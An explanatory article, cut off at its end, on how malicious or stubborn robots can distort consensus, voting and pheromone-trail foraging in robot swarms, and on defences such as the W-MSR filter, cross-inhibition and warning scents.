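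One controller may still be easier to guard than a hundred robots scattered over a disaster area. If an attacker had a 1% chance of taking over any one machine, there would be a 1% chance of losing the controller, but a 63% chance that a swarm of a hundred contained at least one hostile robot. However, an attacker who takes over the controller commands the whole fleet, whereas a hostile robot in a swarm can do only as much harm as the swarm's rules allow. A centrally controlled fleet can also contain hostile robots, which can send false information to the controller.

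Zhou and Hunt propose fleets that can switch to swarming if their controller is compromised. The robots would reject suspicious commands and make decisions with their neighbours instead. This would expose them to false messages from those neighbours, and an attacker who already had a robot in the fleet might trigger the switch on purpose.

A central authority could check each robot that joins a swarm, but Zakir and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of an open, decentralised swarm. Without such a check, an attacker may be able to add as many robots as it needs, so even a rule that requires a large share of the swarm to agree offers little protection.

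## How can one lying robot move an estimate that the swarm shares?

When robots in a connected swarm repeatedly average their estimates, one robot that always reports the same false value eventually pulls all the others to that value. Averaging seems safer than the rule in Sargeant's search, where robots keep only the best-looking directions, because each report counts for only part of the result, but the false value is counted again in every round.

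### Repeated averaging

Suppose that each robot *i* holds a number *x*ᵢ, such as its estimate of the share of white tiles on a floor. In every round it hears its neighbours' numbers and updates its own:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

The sum covers the robot itself and its neighbours. The weights *w*ᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1, so the new value lies between the lowest and highest values that went into it. In the simplest version, a robot with *d* neighbours gives every value the weight 1/(*d*+1). If all robots follow the rule in a fixed network, and information from at least one robot can reach all the others, their values converge to a single number.

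Now suppose that one robot ignores the rule and always reports *c*. Let *e*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ − *c* be the distance between robot *j*'s value and the liar's. Because the weights add up to 1, subtracting *c* from both sides of the update gives

*e*ᵢ(*t*+1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *e*ⱼ(*t*)

The liar's distance from its own value is zero. A robot that hears the liar gives some weight to that zero, so the weights on honest values add up to less than 1, and the robot's new distance is smaller than the largest in the swarm. Its neighbours include this smaller distance in their own averages, and the reduction spreads to every robot that the liar can influence directly or through others. Over many rounds, all the distances shrink to zero. Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, prove this with matrices and conclude that a single misbehaving member can steer the network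 to any value it chooses.

Five robots that all hear each other are enough to see the effect. Four are honest and start at 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the fifth always reports 100. After one round with equal weights, every honest robot holds (10 + 11 + 12 + 13 + 100)/5 = 29.2. After ten rounds they hold about 90.5, and after twenty about 99. For *n* fully connected robots, one of them a liar, with an honest average of *m* at the start, the honest estimate after *t* rounds is

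*c* − (*c* − *m*)(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ

A larger swarm only delays the outcome. With 100 robots, the honest estimate moves 1% of the way to the liar's value in the first round and is halfway there after 69 rounds.

The stubborn robot may just have a stuck sensor, but the honest robots' measurements still end up with no influence on the result, as *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation* (2013) points out. If two stubborn robots hold different values, the honest robots may never agree. A single liar that keeps changing its value can also prevent agreement.

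The same effect can be useful when the robot is a legitimate leader, since the averaging rule works the same way for a leader as for an impostor. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (Zhang and Sundaram, 2011) traces the result to research on flocking, where a "leader" with a constant heading turns the whole group.

### Dropping the extreme values

The best-known defence is a filter called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced. Zhang and Sundaram adapted it from older algorithms, most of which assumed that every computer could hear every other. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, then worked out which networks it needs. Each robot assumes that at most *F* of its neighbours are lying, without knowing which ones. In every round it does the following:

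1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it drops the *F* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own, which it never drops.

With *F* = 1, the first round in the five-robot example goes like this:

| Robot's own value | Values it drops | Values it averages | New value |
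|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 11.5 |
| 11 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 12 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 13 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |

The robot at 10 drops nothing from below, because no neighbour has a lower value. Plain averaging would have put all four at 29.2.

The filter works without identifying the liar. If a robot keeps a liar's value that is higher than its own, it must have dropped *F* values at least as high. At most *F* neighbours are lying and the robot has kept one liar's value, so at least one of the dropped values came from an honest robot. The false value is therefore no higher than some honest one. The same argument applies to values lower than the robot's own, so honest robots' estimates can never leave the range in which they started. A fixed cut-off, such as ignoring any value more than one unit away, gives no such protection, because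 a liar can stay just inside it and slowly shift the group's estimates.

### Safe agreement can still be inaccurate

LeBlanc and colleagues count the filter as successful if the honest robots converge to one value and never leave the range of their starting values. Such agreement is safe but may be inaccurate. In the example, three robots stay at 12 and the fourth climbs towards them, so the group settles on 12 although the honest average is 11.5. The liar shifted the result even though no robot used its number. The others dropped its 100 as the highest value instead of the honest 13, but still dropped the honest 10 as the lowest. If the liar had reported −100, the group would have settled on 11.

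A less extreme lie can move the estimate slightly more. If the liar always reports 13, some of the robots count that value in the first round. From the second round on, 13 is higher than every honest value, so all the robots drop it, and the group settles at about 12.1. A liar has much less freedom in this fully connected group of five than in a simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues, which had 14 nodes with the best-connected one compromised. They write that the liar there could still drive the others to any value in the honest range by holding that value constant.

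Safe agreement only keeps the result within the range of the honest estimates, so its usefulness depends on how narrow that range is. If several thermometers in a room all read between 20 and 21 degrees, any value in that range is good enough. But in the floor experiments by Zakir and colleagues, honest estimates varied widely. If honest robots start with estimates between 5% and 60% when the true share is 25%, safe agreement permits a result of 60%. The guarantee is weakest when measurements are noisy, which is when combining them matters most.

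According to *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022), no resilient algorithm can guarantee the true average, so a better filter can't fully solve this problem. A liar could, for example, start with a false measurement and then follow every rule, which makes it indistinguishable from an honest robot with an unusual measurement. The paper proposes that robots keep giving some weight to their own first value, which limits how far others can shift their estimates but also prevents full agreement. In a simulated network where each member had only three neighbours and two were malicious, this method did better than W-MSR.

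### How well connected the swarm has to be

Honest robots can stay in a safe range without ever agreeing. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots in two groups of four, where each robot hears its own group and two members of the other. Suppose that all eight are honest, one group holds 10, the other holds 20, and *F* is 2. The filter then makes each robot drop the two values from the other group, so no robot ever changes its value and the groups never agree, even without an attacker.

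By the usual measure this network is well connected, since splitting it would take the removal of at least five robots. The filter needs something else, which is that some robot hears enough outsiders directly. LeBlanc and colleagues build on a property that Zhang and Sundaram introduced, called *r*-robustness. Let *N*ᵢ now stand for the set of robot *i*'s neighbours. A group *S* is *r*-reachable if at least one of its members has at least *r* neighbours outside the group:

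there is an *i* in *S* with |*N*ᵢ \ *S*| ≥ *r*

A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-empty groups that share no robots, at least one of the two groups is *r*-reachable. In the example above, no robot has more than two neighbours outside its own group of four, so the network is not 3-robust.

A stricter version, (*r*, *s*)-robustness, also counts how many robots have enough outside neighbours. Let *X*(*S*) be the members of *S* with at least *r* neighbours outside *S*. For any two such groups *S*₁ and *S*₂, at least one of these conditions must hold:

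- |*X*(*S*₁)| = |*S*₁|, so every member of the first group qualifies
- |*X*(*S*₂)| = |*S*₂|, so every member of the second group qualifies
- |*X*(*S*₁)| + |*X*(*S*₂)| ≥ *s*, so at least *s* robots qualify in total

The theorems depend on what the lying robots can do. LeBlanc and colleagues call a robot "malicious" if it sends the same false value to all its neighbours, as in a radio broadcast. They use "Byzantine" more narrowly than most swarm researchers, for attackers that may also send different values to different neighbours. The theorems below assume that the network is fixed, that robots update in step, and that all honest robots run the filter with the same *F*.

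| What liars can send | Number of liars | Network needed for safe agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The same value to all neighbours | At most *F* in the whole swarm | (*F*+1, *F*+1)-robust (necessary and sufficient) |
| The same value to all neighbours | At most *F* among any honest robot's neighbours | (2*F*+1)-robust is sufficient, (*F*+1)-robust is necessary |
| Different values to different neighbours | At most *F*, counted either way | The honest robots' own network is (*F*+1)-robust (necessary and sufficient) |

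The proof of the first theorem starts from the assumption that the honest robots never agree, so one group stays near the highest value and another near the lowest. Robustness ensures that at least one honest robot in these groups has *F*+1 neighbours outside its own group. If it belongs to the top group, those neighbours all have lower values. The robot can drop only *F* of them, so it must average in at least one, and its value falls. Repeating the argument shows that one group eventually empties, which contradicts the assumption that they stay apart.

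When the limit of *F* liars applies to each neighbourhood, the swarm may contain many more than *F*, so a robot needs more outside neighbours. If it has 2*F*+1 outside neighbours, *F* may be lying and the robot may drop *F* honest values, which still leaves one honest value. LeBlanc and colleagues show that 2*F*-robustness is not always enough.

The fully connected group of five is 3-robust, which is just enough for *F* = 1. Four robots would be too few, because a network of *n* robots has a robustness of at most *n*/2, rounded up. A swarm therefore needs at least 4*F*+1 robots to be (2*F*+1)-robust.

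These are worst-case conditions, so a network that does not meet them may still reach agreement if the liars happen to be in harmless positions. But an attacker, unlike a random fault, can choose its targets. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) gives the example of a network that stays connected only through one particular node. A single random fault among *n* nodes has only a 1/*n* chance of hitting that node, while an attacker who knows the network can target it deliberately.

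### What the filter costs

Designers have to choose *F* before they know how many liars there will be. If *F* is too low, the protection can disappear. If a second liar at 100 is added to the example and *F* stays at 1, the honest robots are at 29.2, 34, 34 and 34 after one round. Each honest robot drops one 100 but keeps the other, so they all eventually converge on 100.

Assuming a high number of malicious robots to be safe makes robots discard more honest values and can prevent agreement, as in the two groups of four. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) lists sensitivity to this estimate among the method's main weaknesses, since a poor estimate can worsen the result or prevent consensus.

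Robots also need many neighbours. If *F* limits the liars in the whole swarm, the theorems imply that each robot needs at least 2*F* neighbours. If *F* limits the liars in each neighbourhood, a (2*F*+1)-robust network is sufficient, and each robot in such a network has at least 2*F*+1 neighbours, or three when *F* is 1. The robots that Zakir and colleagues simulated have such a short range that about 200 of them, scattered at random over the arena, would be needed for each to have three neighbours at a time on average. Gava, Vékássy and colleagues (2023), in *Community Consensus*, consider such requirements impractical in large networks. They instead work out when well-connected parts of a network will each agree internally even if the whole network does not.

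The definition of robustness covers every possible pair of groups, so counting neighbours is not enough to check whether a network is robust. The problem belongs to a class that computer scientists consider intractable for large networks. Robustness is also easy to confuse with ordinary connectivity. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) states that W-MSR works if splitting the network would require removing at least 2*F*+1 robots. The two groups of four meet that condition with *F* = 2 and still never agree.

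Wardega and colleagues are right, however, that the filter can suppress true reports. Suppose five honest, fully connected robots all hold 10, and one then discovers that the value has changed to 20. With *F* = 1, the other four drop its report as an extreme and stay at 10. The robot that discovered the change averages its 20 with three of their values, so its estimate falls to 12.5 and then gradually returns to 10. If two robots discover the change, each of the others drops one 20 and keeps the other, so the news spreads. In general, *F*+1 robots must observe a change independently before the rest respond. This is a serious drawback in a search, where the first robot to find a survivor may be the only one nearby. Wardega and colleagues propose a protocol based on accusations between robots, in which one observer is enough.

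Like plain averaging, the filter does not suit votes between separate options, and it can also fail for positions on a map. If some honest robots propose the point (0, 0) and others propose (10, 10), filtering each coordinate separately could produce (0, 10). Each coordinate is within the honest range, but the point is not on the line between the two proposals.

### Keeping a moving team connected

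Moving robots keep losing neighbours and gaining new ones. They can still reach agreement, since LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the network only has to be robust regularly, not in every round. In one simulation they removed about half the links in nine out of every ten rounds, and agreement was still reached, but took longer. However, nothing guarantees that a moving team's network will become robust often enough by chance.

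In *Resilient Flocking for Mobile Robot Teams*, Saulnier, Saldaña and colleagues (2017) therefore made robots move closer together whenever their network became too weak. The robots used W-MSR to agree on a heading. Because the robustness of a changing network can't be calculated quickly, the researchers instead used algebraic connectivity, λ₂, which is much easier to compute from the pattern of links. A network is always at least λ₂/2-robust, so keeping λ₂ above 4*F* is enough for W-MSR to work. This test is cautious and may require more links than the filter needs.

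The simulations used 20 robots, with a liar in the middle of the group, where it would have the most influence. Two liars with constant headings failed to control the team when *F* was 2, and so did one liar with a changing heading when *F* was 1. When the team used plain averaging instead of the filter, all the other robots adopted the liar's heading. They also did so when the team used the filter but kept λ₂ above only 2 instead of the required 4, even though the team had started out robust enough.

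The method assumes that liars move as instructed and lie only in their messages. It also requires every robot to know λ₂, a property of the whole network. Robots could compute λ₂ together, but the known ways of doing so rely on truthful messages. Saulnier and colleagues left this problem for later work.

Staying close together also conflicts with tasks that require a swarm to spread out. Saldaña, Prorok and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient Consensus for Time-Varying Networks of Dynamic Agents*, avoid permanent crowding by having each robot store the latest value from every neighbour it has met during a fixed period. The robot then filters the stored values as if they had all just arrived. With this method, it is enough for all the links from that period, taken together, to form a robust network.

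In their simulation, 16 robots patrolled a circle and had to agree on its radius. They repeatedly formed groups of four, then split up and joined different neighbours. At any moment a robot had either no neighbours or three, but over a full cycle it had six, enough for *F* = 1. One robot that reported a constantly changing radius prevented agreement when the others didn't use the filter, but the honest robots converged when they did. A disadvantage of the method is that robots rely partly on old values. As before, the liar also had to keep to the agreed movements.

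Changing networks remain difficult to defend. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) simulated followers that had to track a legitimate leader while the network cycled through three weakly connected patterns. The followers failed with both W-MSR and the version with memory, but three of them succeeded with a new algorithm.

### Learning whom to trust

One way to avoid choosing *F* is to let robots judge their neighbours by their record. *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (Huang, Liu and Shi, 2026) describes a method in which each robot takes the median of its neighbours' values and measures how far each neighbour is from that median. The robot adds up these distances over time, counting older ones less, and gives neighbours with large totals less weight or none. In the five-robot example, the robot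 at 10 would find a median of 12.5, with the honest neighbours at most 1.5 away and the liar 87.5 away.

The method also works for positions and other quantities with several components, and Huang and colleagues report that it detected liars more accurately than older methods. But instead of the limit *F*, it assumes that most of each honest robot's neighbours are honest, that the honest robots form a connected network of their own, and that the links stay fixed and deliver every message. Few swarms have such links. A lone robot with true but surprising information could also lose its reputation, because its reports would be far from the median.

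Robots can resist false reports better if they have evidence other than the reported values. In some recent methods, robots judge whether others are trustworthy from physical properties of the radio signals they receive. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* describes such evidence as a way to make consensus resilient without a dense network, even if some of the judgements are wrong.

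Reliable judgements can even restore accuracy. *Trustworthy Distributed Average Consensus based on Locally Assessed Trust Evaluations* (2023) simulated five nodes, one of which added random errors to its value. Once the other nodes had identified it as untrustworthy, they removed its influence, including its earlier errors, and reached the exact average of the trustworthy nodes after about 30 rounds. W-MSR cannot do this because it does not identify the lying robot.

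## How can a stubborn minority decide a swarm's vote?

Robots voting between two sites cannot filter out extreme values, because neither vote is more extreme than the other. They face a simpler kind of attacker, the zealot, which keeps advertising one option and never changes its opinion. Each of its messages looks exactly like one from an honest supporter of that option.

### Copying neighbours and following majorities

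Simple robots usually either copy the opinion of one random neighbour (the voter model) or adopt the most common opinion among several neighbours (the majority rule). Because robots advertise better options more, both rules can lead the swarm to agree even when the options differ only slightly in quality.

Suppose 100 robots are evenly split between site A, with a quality of 1, and site B, with a quality of 0.8. B's supporters send only 80% as many messages as A's, so 50/(50 + 40) = 56% of the messages are for A. If every robot copies one random message, A has 56% of the robots after one round, and the ratio of A's supporters to B's grows by a quarter each round. A has about 90% of the robots after ten rounds and 99% after twenty, although no robot has compared the two sites.

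The majority rule is faster than copying. If each robot follows the majority of three messages, A has 58% after the first round. But this rule can also amplify a lead for B, the worse site. If A starts with only 30% of the robots, it has 35% of the messages. Copying raises A's support to 35%, but the majority rule cuts it to 28%, and B goes on to win.

### A small model of a vote with zealots

*Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals* (Antonic, Zakir and colleagues, 2024) models how zealots can cause deadlock or a worse choice in a large swarm where any robot is equally likely to hear any other. In the model, a decision counts as made once 70% of the ordinary robots agree.

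The voter model gives the simplest case. Let *x* be the share of ordinary robots that support A, *q* the quality of B when A's is 1, and *z* the number of zealots for B divided by the number of ordinary robots. The zealots advertise B as often as if it were the best possible site. Messages for A are then proportional to *x*, and messages for B to *q*(1 − *x*) + *z*. A gains a robot when a supporter of B copies a message for A, and loses one in the opposite case, so the change in *x* is proportional to

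(1 − *x*)*x* − *x*[*q*(1 − *x*) + *z*] = *x*[(1 − *q*)(1 − *x*) − *z*]

Support for A settles where the last bracket is zero:

*x*\* = 1 − *z*/(1 − *q*)

If B is 80% as good as A, five zealots per 100 ordinary robots leave A with 75% support. Ten zealots leave the swarm evenly split, and twenty win over every ordinary robot. If B is 95% as good, five are enough to win them all over. In this model, an attacker needs more zealots to force a worse choice. This protection depends on zealots advertising no more often than ordinary robots can, because a zealot that sends twice as many messages has the effect of two.

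To cause deadlock, an attacker can place zealots on both sides. If the two sites are equally good, and *z*ₐ and *z*ᵦ are the shares of zealots for A and B, the same calculation gives

*x*\* = *z*ₐ/(*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)

When each option has the same number of zealots, they keep pulling the swarm back towards an even split, however few they are. In a real swarm, chance moves support away from this point, so majorities form and dissolve again. Earlier theoretical work found that a single zealot for each option is enough to prevent stable agreement.

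### Robots that can judge quality

Robots can resist zealots only if their own judgement affects the vote. In *Robot swarm democracy*, De Masi, Prasetyo and colleagues (2021) simulated 1,000 robots choosing between two sites, one of them up to twice as good as the other. Zealots for the better site made up 1.25% of the swarm, and zealots for the worse site made up between 0% and 50%. The remaining robots were either informed, which meant they advertised a better site for longer, or uninformed, which meant they advertised every site for the same time.

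When all the ordinary robots were uninformed, the site with more zealots almost always won, even if the other was twice as good. The better site won when all of them were informed, unless the worse one had too many zealots. De Masi and colleagues put that limit at about 10% of the swarm, but in their results it rises with the difference in quality between the sites.

Often only some robots need to be informed. With majority voting and 5% zealots for the worse site, a large enough share of informed robots secured the better site if it was at least 1.2 times as good as the other. With 10% zealots, the better site had to be at least 1.4 times as good. With 20%, adding informed robots made much less difference.

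The researchers also ran tests with Kilobots, small and cheap robots that communicate by infrared. They ran only ten trials of each rule, using 20 robots for the voter model and 40 for the majority rule. The results broadly matched the simulations. Under the voter model, a much better site could still win with about 25% zealots. Under the majority rule, with similar numbers of zealots, the swarm sometimes chose the better site and sometimes the worse one. De Masi and colleagues therefore consider the voter model more robust in practice.

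Antonic and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, partly because they measure failure differently. They score a deadlock as the loss of the best option's entire value, and a wrong choice as the loss of only the difference in value between the options. This scoring favours a rule that nearly always produces some decision. Their analysis is also purely mathematical and leaves out the chance fluctuations that can push a small swarm towards the wrong site. The majority rule is therefore the better defence against deadlock, but it is less clear that it is better at preventing a wrong choice.

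Majority voting also requires more communication. In most of the calculations, a robot using it reads eight messages at each step instead of one. But swarms in which 15% to 20% of the robots copied a single neighbour performed as well on average as swarms that used only the majority rule.

### Making opponents undecided

House-hunting honeybees inspired another defence, cross-inhibition. A robot that hears an opinion different from its own becomes undecided and stops advertising, then adopts the next opinion it hears. To change sides, it must hear two messages in a row for the other side, which favours whichever option is ahead. If 80% of messages support A and robots copy single messages, a supporter of B is four times as likely to switch as a supporter of A. With cross-inhibition, a supporter of B is 16 times as likely as a supporter of A to switch within two messages.

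Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, compared the two rules on 100 Kilobots. The two options were equally good, the swarm started evenly split, and half of the zealots supported each option.

| Rule | Zealots among the 100 robots | Outcome over one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Voter model | 4 | Undecided most of the time, with unstable majorities |
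| Voter model | 20 | No agreement |
| Cross-inhibition | 20 | Quick agreement, which lasted |
| Cross-inhibition | 30 | Large majorities, but the swarm changed sides more than once |

The equations for cross-inhibition predict a permanent deadlock only when zealots make up more than 40% of the swarm. With 20 zealots among 100 robots, the equations predict that about 69 of the 80 ordinary robots will support one option, one or two will support the other, and ten will support neither.

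These experiments tested resistance to deadlock, since neither option was worse. An attacker who wants a worse option chosen would put all the zealots on that side. Solving the equations of Antonic and colleagues for 100 ordinary robots, with B 80% as good as A, gives the following numbers of robots that support A in the end:

| Zealots for B | Voter model, even start | Cross-inhibition, even start | Cross-inhibition, all start with A |
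|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 94 | 94 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 87 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against five zealots, cross-inhibition is clearly better than copying. Against ten, it preserves an existing agreement on A, but it turns a vote that starts evenly split, and would otherwise deadlock, into unanimous support for B.

Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, studied such one-sided pressure more generally. They showed that zealots, altered messages and robots' occasional observations of their own have mathematically equivalent effects in a large, well-mixed swarm. In each case, some opinion updates depend on information that does not reflect the other robots' opinions. Suppose only 5% of updates are of this kind, and three quarters of those favour a site 92% as good as the best one. A swarm whose robots copy one message at a time then ends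 up evenly split.

With cross-inhibition, the swarm still reached a clear majority when up to about 40% of updates were of this kind, as long as robots treated the information like any other message. This condition holds for zealots and altered messages, because a robot cannot distinguish them from honest robots and messages. But the majority sometimes favoured the worse option. Without interference, larger swarms made this mistake less often, because chance fluctuations mattered less. With more than two options and interference that favoured none of them, swarms using cross-inhibition deadlocked at lower levels of interference.

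The same study included 24 experiments with 50 physical Kilobots, and the results closely matched the predictions. However, the interference came from robots that occasionally adopted the colour of the floor beneath them instead of listening to a neighbour, and none of the robots was hostile.

### Altered messages and reluctant robots

An attacker may also be able to change honest robots' messages without adding any robots. *Swarm attack* (Primiero, Tuci and colleagues, 2018) simulated an attack that modified data passing between authorised members of a swarm. The robots were supposed to agree on the opinion that most of them held, but the adversaries hindered this when the robots used a baseline method.

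In the proposed defence, each robot adjusts its probability of changing its opinion as new messages contradict or confirm that opinion, without trying to identify the adversaries. Primiero and colleagues found the rule highly efficient in several, but not all, of the conditions they simulated. The probability tended to fall towards zero, so the robots eventually hardly changed their opinions.

The voting model suggests that such reluctance delays zealots without reducing the support they eventually win. If every robot acts on only one in a thousand messages that contradict it, each opinion gains and loses supporters a thousand times more slowly, but the balance between gains and losses stays the same. The delay is useful if the swarm already has a correct majority and can finish its task in time.

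An adaptive rule could do more than delay the attack if it made robots in the majority less likely to switch opinions than robots in the minority. But it would also entrench the majority when the majority was wrong.

### Learning how much weight to give a message

Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi (2022), in *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem*, used machine learning to train simulated robots to resist false reports. The robots had to decide whether a floor had more white or black tiles. Each kept a running score between 0 and 1, which in the standard version it updated after every message:

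new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × reported colour

White counts as 1 and black as 0. With these weights, a robot that is certain the floor is mostly white must receive seven reports of black in a row before its score falls below one half. If each message had a weight of 0.4, two reports would be enough.

During training, 5% of the robots were malicious and always reported the wrong colour. The others learned to give more weight to the correct colour and less to the wrong one. Wise and colleagues then replaced this learned weighting with simple formulas, which also worked well and needed less computing power. In the final tests, the robots used learning only to choose between sensing the floor and broadcasting.

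Those tests used 100 robots, and performance changed little when 10% of them were malicious. Raising the malicious share from zero to 90% reduced the proportion of correct decisions by only 13 percentage points with fixed weights and 15 with weights that changed during the run. The difference was not statistically significant, so there is no evidence that changing the weights made the swarm more resilient.

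The apparent tolerance of 90% malicious robots is also misleading. The malicious robots all started next to each other, and every robot could communicate only with those on the eight surrounding tiles. The honest robots decided within minutes, before the two groups had mixed much. Wise and colleagues acknowledge this and expect scattered malicious robots to do more damage.

If keeping groups apart can limit an attack, a swarm might use its movement as a defence. *A bio-inspired spatial defence strategy for collective decision making in self-organized swarms* considers adversaries that advertise bad options for unusually long, and mainly proposes reducing some robots' mobility.

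### Harder to mislead, slower to correct

All these defences make a swarm less responsive to individual messages, whether false or true. Wise and colleagues found that giving messages more weight led to faster but less accurate decisions. Reina and colleagues simulated swarms that had already agreed on the worse of two options. Swarms using the voter model soon moved to the better one, but those using cross-inhibition rarely did so in a reasonable time when the options were similar in quality and there were few zealots.

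An attacker can exploit this by acting early. In the example with 100 ordinary robots, ten zealots can win an evenly split vote under cross-inhibition, but overturning an agreement on A would take about 18. If the zealots win completely, removing them does not restore the correct choice, because no ordinary robot is left to advertise A.

The swarm can recover only if some robots look at the options again for themselves or keep advertising the rejected one. Designers therefore sometimes include a few zealots so that the swarm can respond if a rejected option later becomes the best. Both remedies have a drawback under the voter model, where even a little information from outside the vote can weaken agreement.

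How stubborn a swarm should be depends on whether a wrong choice or a failure to choose would harm it more. Honeybees may have evolved their inhibitory signal because a divided swarm is so dangerous to them. Ants have no such signal, possibly because a colony that splits during a move can reunite days later.

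## How can false traces in the environment trap a swarm?

Robots that follow trails respond to marks on the ground, so anyone who can make the same marks can misdirect them. In one simulation, four malicious ants in a colony of 1,024 cut food collection to about 5% of its normal level.

In trail-based foraging, robots that have found something lay traces on their way back, and searching robots head for the strongest trace nearby. Traces fade unless other robots renew them.

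How fast traces fade makes a big difference to whether a swarm gets trapped. In simulations without an attacker, described in *From Pheromones to Policies* (2025), a swarm with short-lived traces moved on easily when the best location changed, but a swarm with long-lasting traces could stay locked onto the old one. A weak false trace can also grow into a strong one, because robots reinforce the trails they follow. In *Pattern Formation and Functionality in Swarm Models*, simulated ants that would not have formed trails by themselves organised around a faint trail that the experimenters had planted, but only when the ants were already close to forming trails.

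### Traces without authors

A patch of scent has a location and a strength, but nothing to show who laid it. A robot that finds it can't tell whether a member of the swarm laid it, or whether that member had found anything. It also can't tell whether ten marks came from ten robots or from one. Defences that judge neighbours by their record, or assume a limit on how many of them send false information, therefore don't work on scent marks.

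In *When Ants Attack*, Zhong and Evans studied a similar problem in computer networks. In the system they examined, small data packets called ants explore routes and update a score for each link on their way back. A hijacked node sent out ten forged ants for every genuine one and drew traffic onto a slower route. Numbering the ants solved this, because nodes could then reject any returning ant they had not seen leave. But the hijacked node could still falsify the travel times that genuine ants carried. Preventing that required digital signatures at every node along the route, which Zhong and Evans consider too demanding for many systems of this kind.

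A scent trail can't carry a number or a signature, and even a signed trail could lead nowhere if a captured robot laid it.

### How a few ants can starve a colony

Aswale, López and colleagues (2022), in *Hacking the Colony*, simulated 1,024 ants over 50,000 time steps, with one nest and one food source. Ants looking for food lay a "home" scent, which helps them find their way back. Ants that have found food lay a "food" scent on the return journey. The strength of newly laid scent is

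1000 · *e*^(−*λτ*)

where *λ* is a constant and *τ* is the time since the ant left the nest (for home scent) or the food (for food scent). Honest food scent is therefore strongest near the food and weakest near the nest. Each trace then loses one unit of strength per second.

The malicious ants have the same abilities as the others, but lay food scent without having found any food. They start in the nest, facing the food source. In the first version of the attack, their scent grew weaker the longer they had been laying it, and the trap failed after roughly 10,000 steps. In a later version, their scent returned to full strength whenever they passed through the nest, so the false scent was strongest where honest food scent is weakest. It soon surrounded the nest, and honest ants circled there instead of leaving to look for food.

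Only the malicious ants reinforced the false trail, because honest ants lay food scent only after finding food. Like the honest ants, the malicious ants follow the strongest food scent, so they kept covering the same ground, and a few of them could maintain a small but very strong barrier. Honest ants that found food got home reliably, because nobody had tampered with the home scent, but most were then trapped at the nest.

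The four malicious ants mentioned above, 0.39% of the colony, had a scent that never faded. Attackers with ordinary scent needed slightly larger numbers. With 32 of them, about 3% of the colony, food collection fell by a factor of about 150. Ordinary scent was already long-lasting in this model, and a trace laid at full strength would outlast the entire run of 800 simulated seconds. When the false scent faded more than about five times as fast as the honest scent, the attackers had to make up a significant share of the colony to cause any disruption.

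Aswale and colleagues changed only how fast the false scent faded, so their work does not show that a swarm can protect itself by making all its traces fade faster. Faster fading would erase true trails too. The attack also had an advantage because it targeted the colony's only food source.

### A scent that warns of false trails

As a defence, Aswale and colleagues gave the honest ants a third scent, which warns others about food trails that lead nowhere. An ant looking for food lays it continuously, with strength

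1000 · *e*^(−*λρ*)

Here *ρ* is the ant's "patience", a counter that runs down while the ant follows food scent. The longer the ant follows a trail without finding food, the stronger its warning becomes. Patience returns to its maximum when the ant finds food, and recovers gradually where there is no food scent. Ants ignore the food scent wherever the warning is stronger than it.

The table shows the average number of food items each honest ant collected under three attacks. In the first two rows, the results with warning scent are for the best patience settings. Without an attack, the average was 21.74.

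| Malicious ants | How fast the false scent fades | No warning scent | With warning scent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (3.13%) | As fast as honest scent | 0.14 | Just over 8 |
| 128 (12.5%) | Five times as fast | 0.12 | Almost 8 |
| 512 (50%) | Never | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Against 32 malicious ants, the warning scent increased food collection about 57-fold, and more than 96% of the honest ants found food at least once. The colony still collected less than 40% of what it would have collected without an attack. When the ants had too little or too much patience, or regained it too slowly, they collected only one to five items each. Ants that were too cautious also doubted genuine trails.

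The defence failed when half the colony was malicious and the false scent never faded. The warning scent faded almost as soon as the ants laid it, and the honest ants stayed in a ring around the nest. This test cannot separate the effect of the attackers' numbers from that of their permanent scent. Results for the warning scent against four malicious ants with permanent scent would help, but Aswale and colleagues did not report them.

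If trails do identify the robots that laid them, a swarm can target the attackers as well as the trails. In *Robust Mitigation Strategy for Misleading Pheromone Trails in Foraging Robot Swarms*, Luna and Lu (2025) simulated 24 foraging robots that share digital waypoints at a central nest. Malicious robots reported waypoints close to capture sites, and any forager that went there was lost. Without attackers, the swarm collected about 85% of the available resources. This fell to 58% with one malicious robot for every ten foragers, and to 44% with one for every two.

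Luna and Lu's defence gives each trail an expected travel time. If a robot that follows the trail does not return in time, the trail's creator gets a strike, and so do robots whose trails are linked to it by location or authorship. The swarm temporarily excludes a robot after five strikes. If the missing robot turns up later, the swarm withdraws a strike or readmits the excluded robots. Luna and Lu report that the defence improved collection by 12% to 16% and reduced captures by up to 66%. But it punishes robots by association, and it can act only after foragers have gone missing.

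### False mines and false scent

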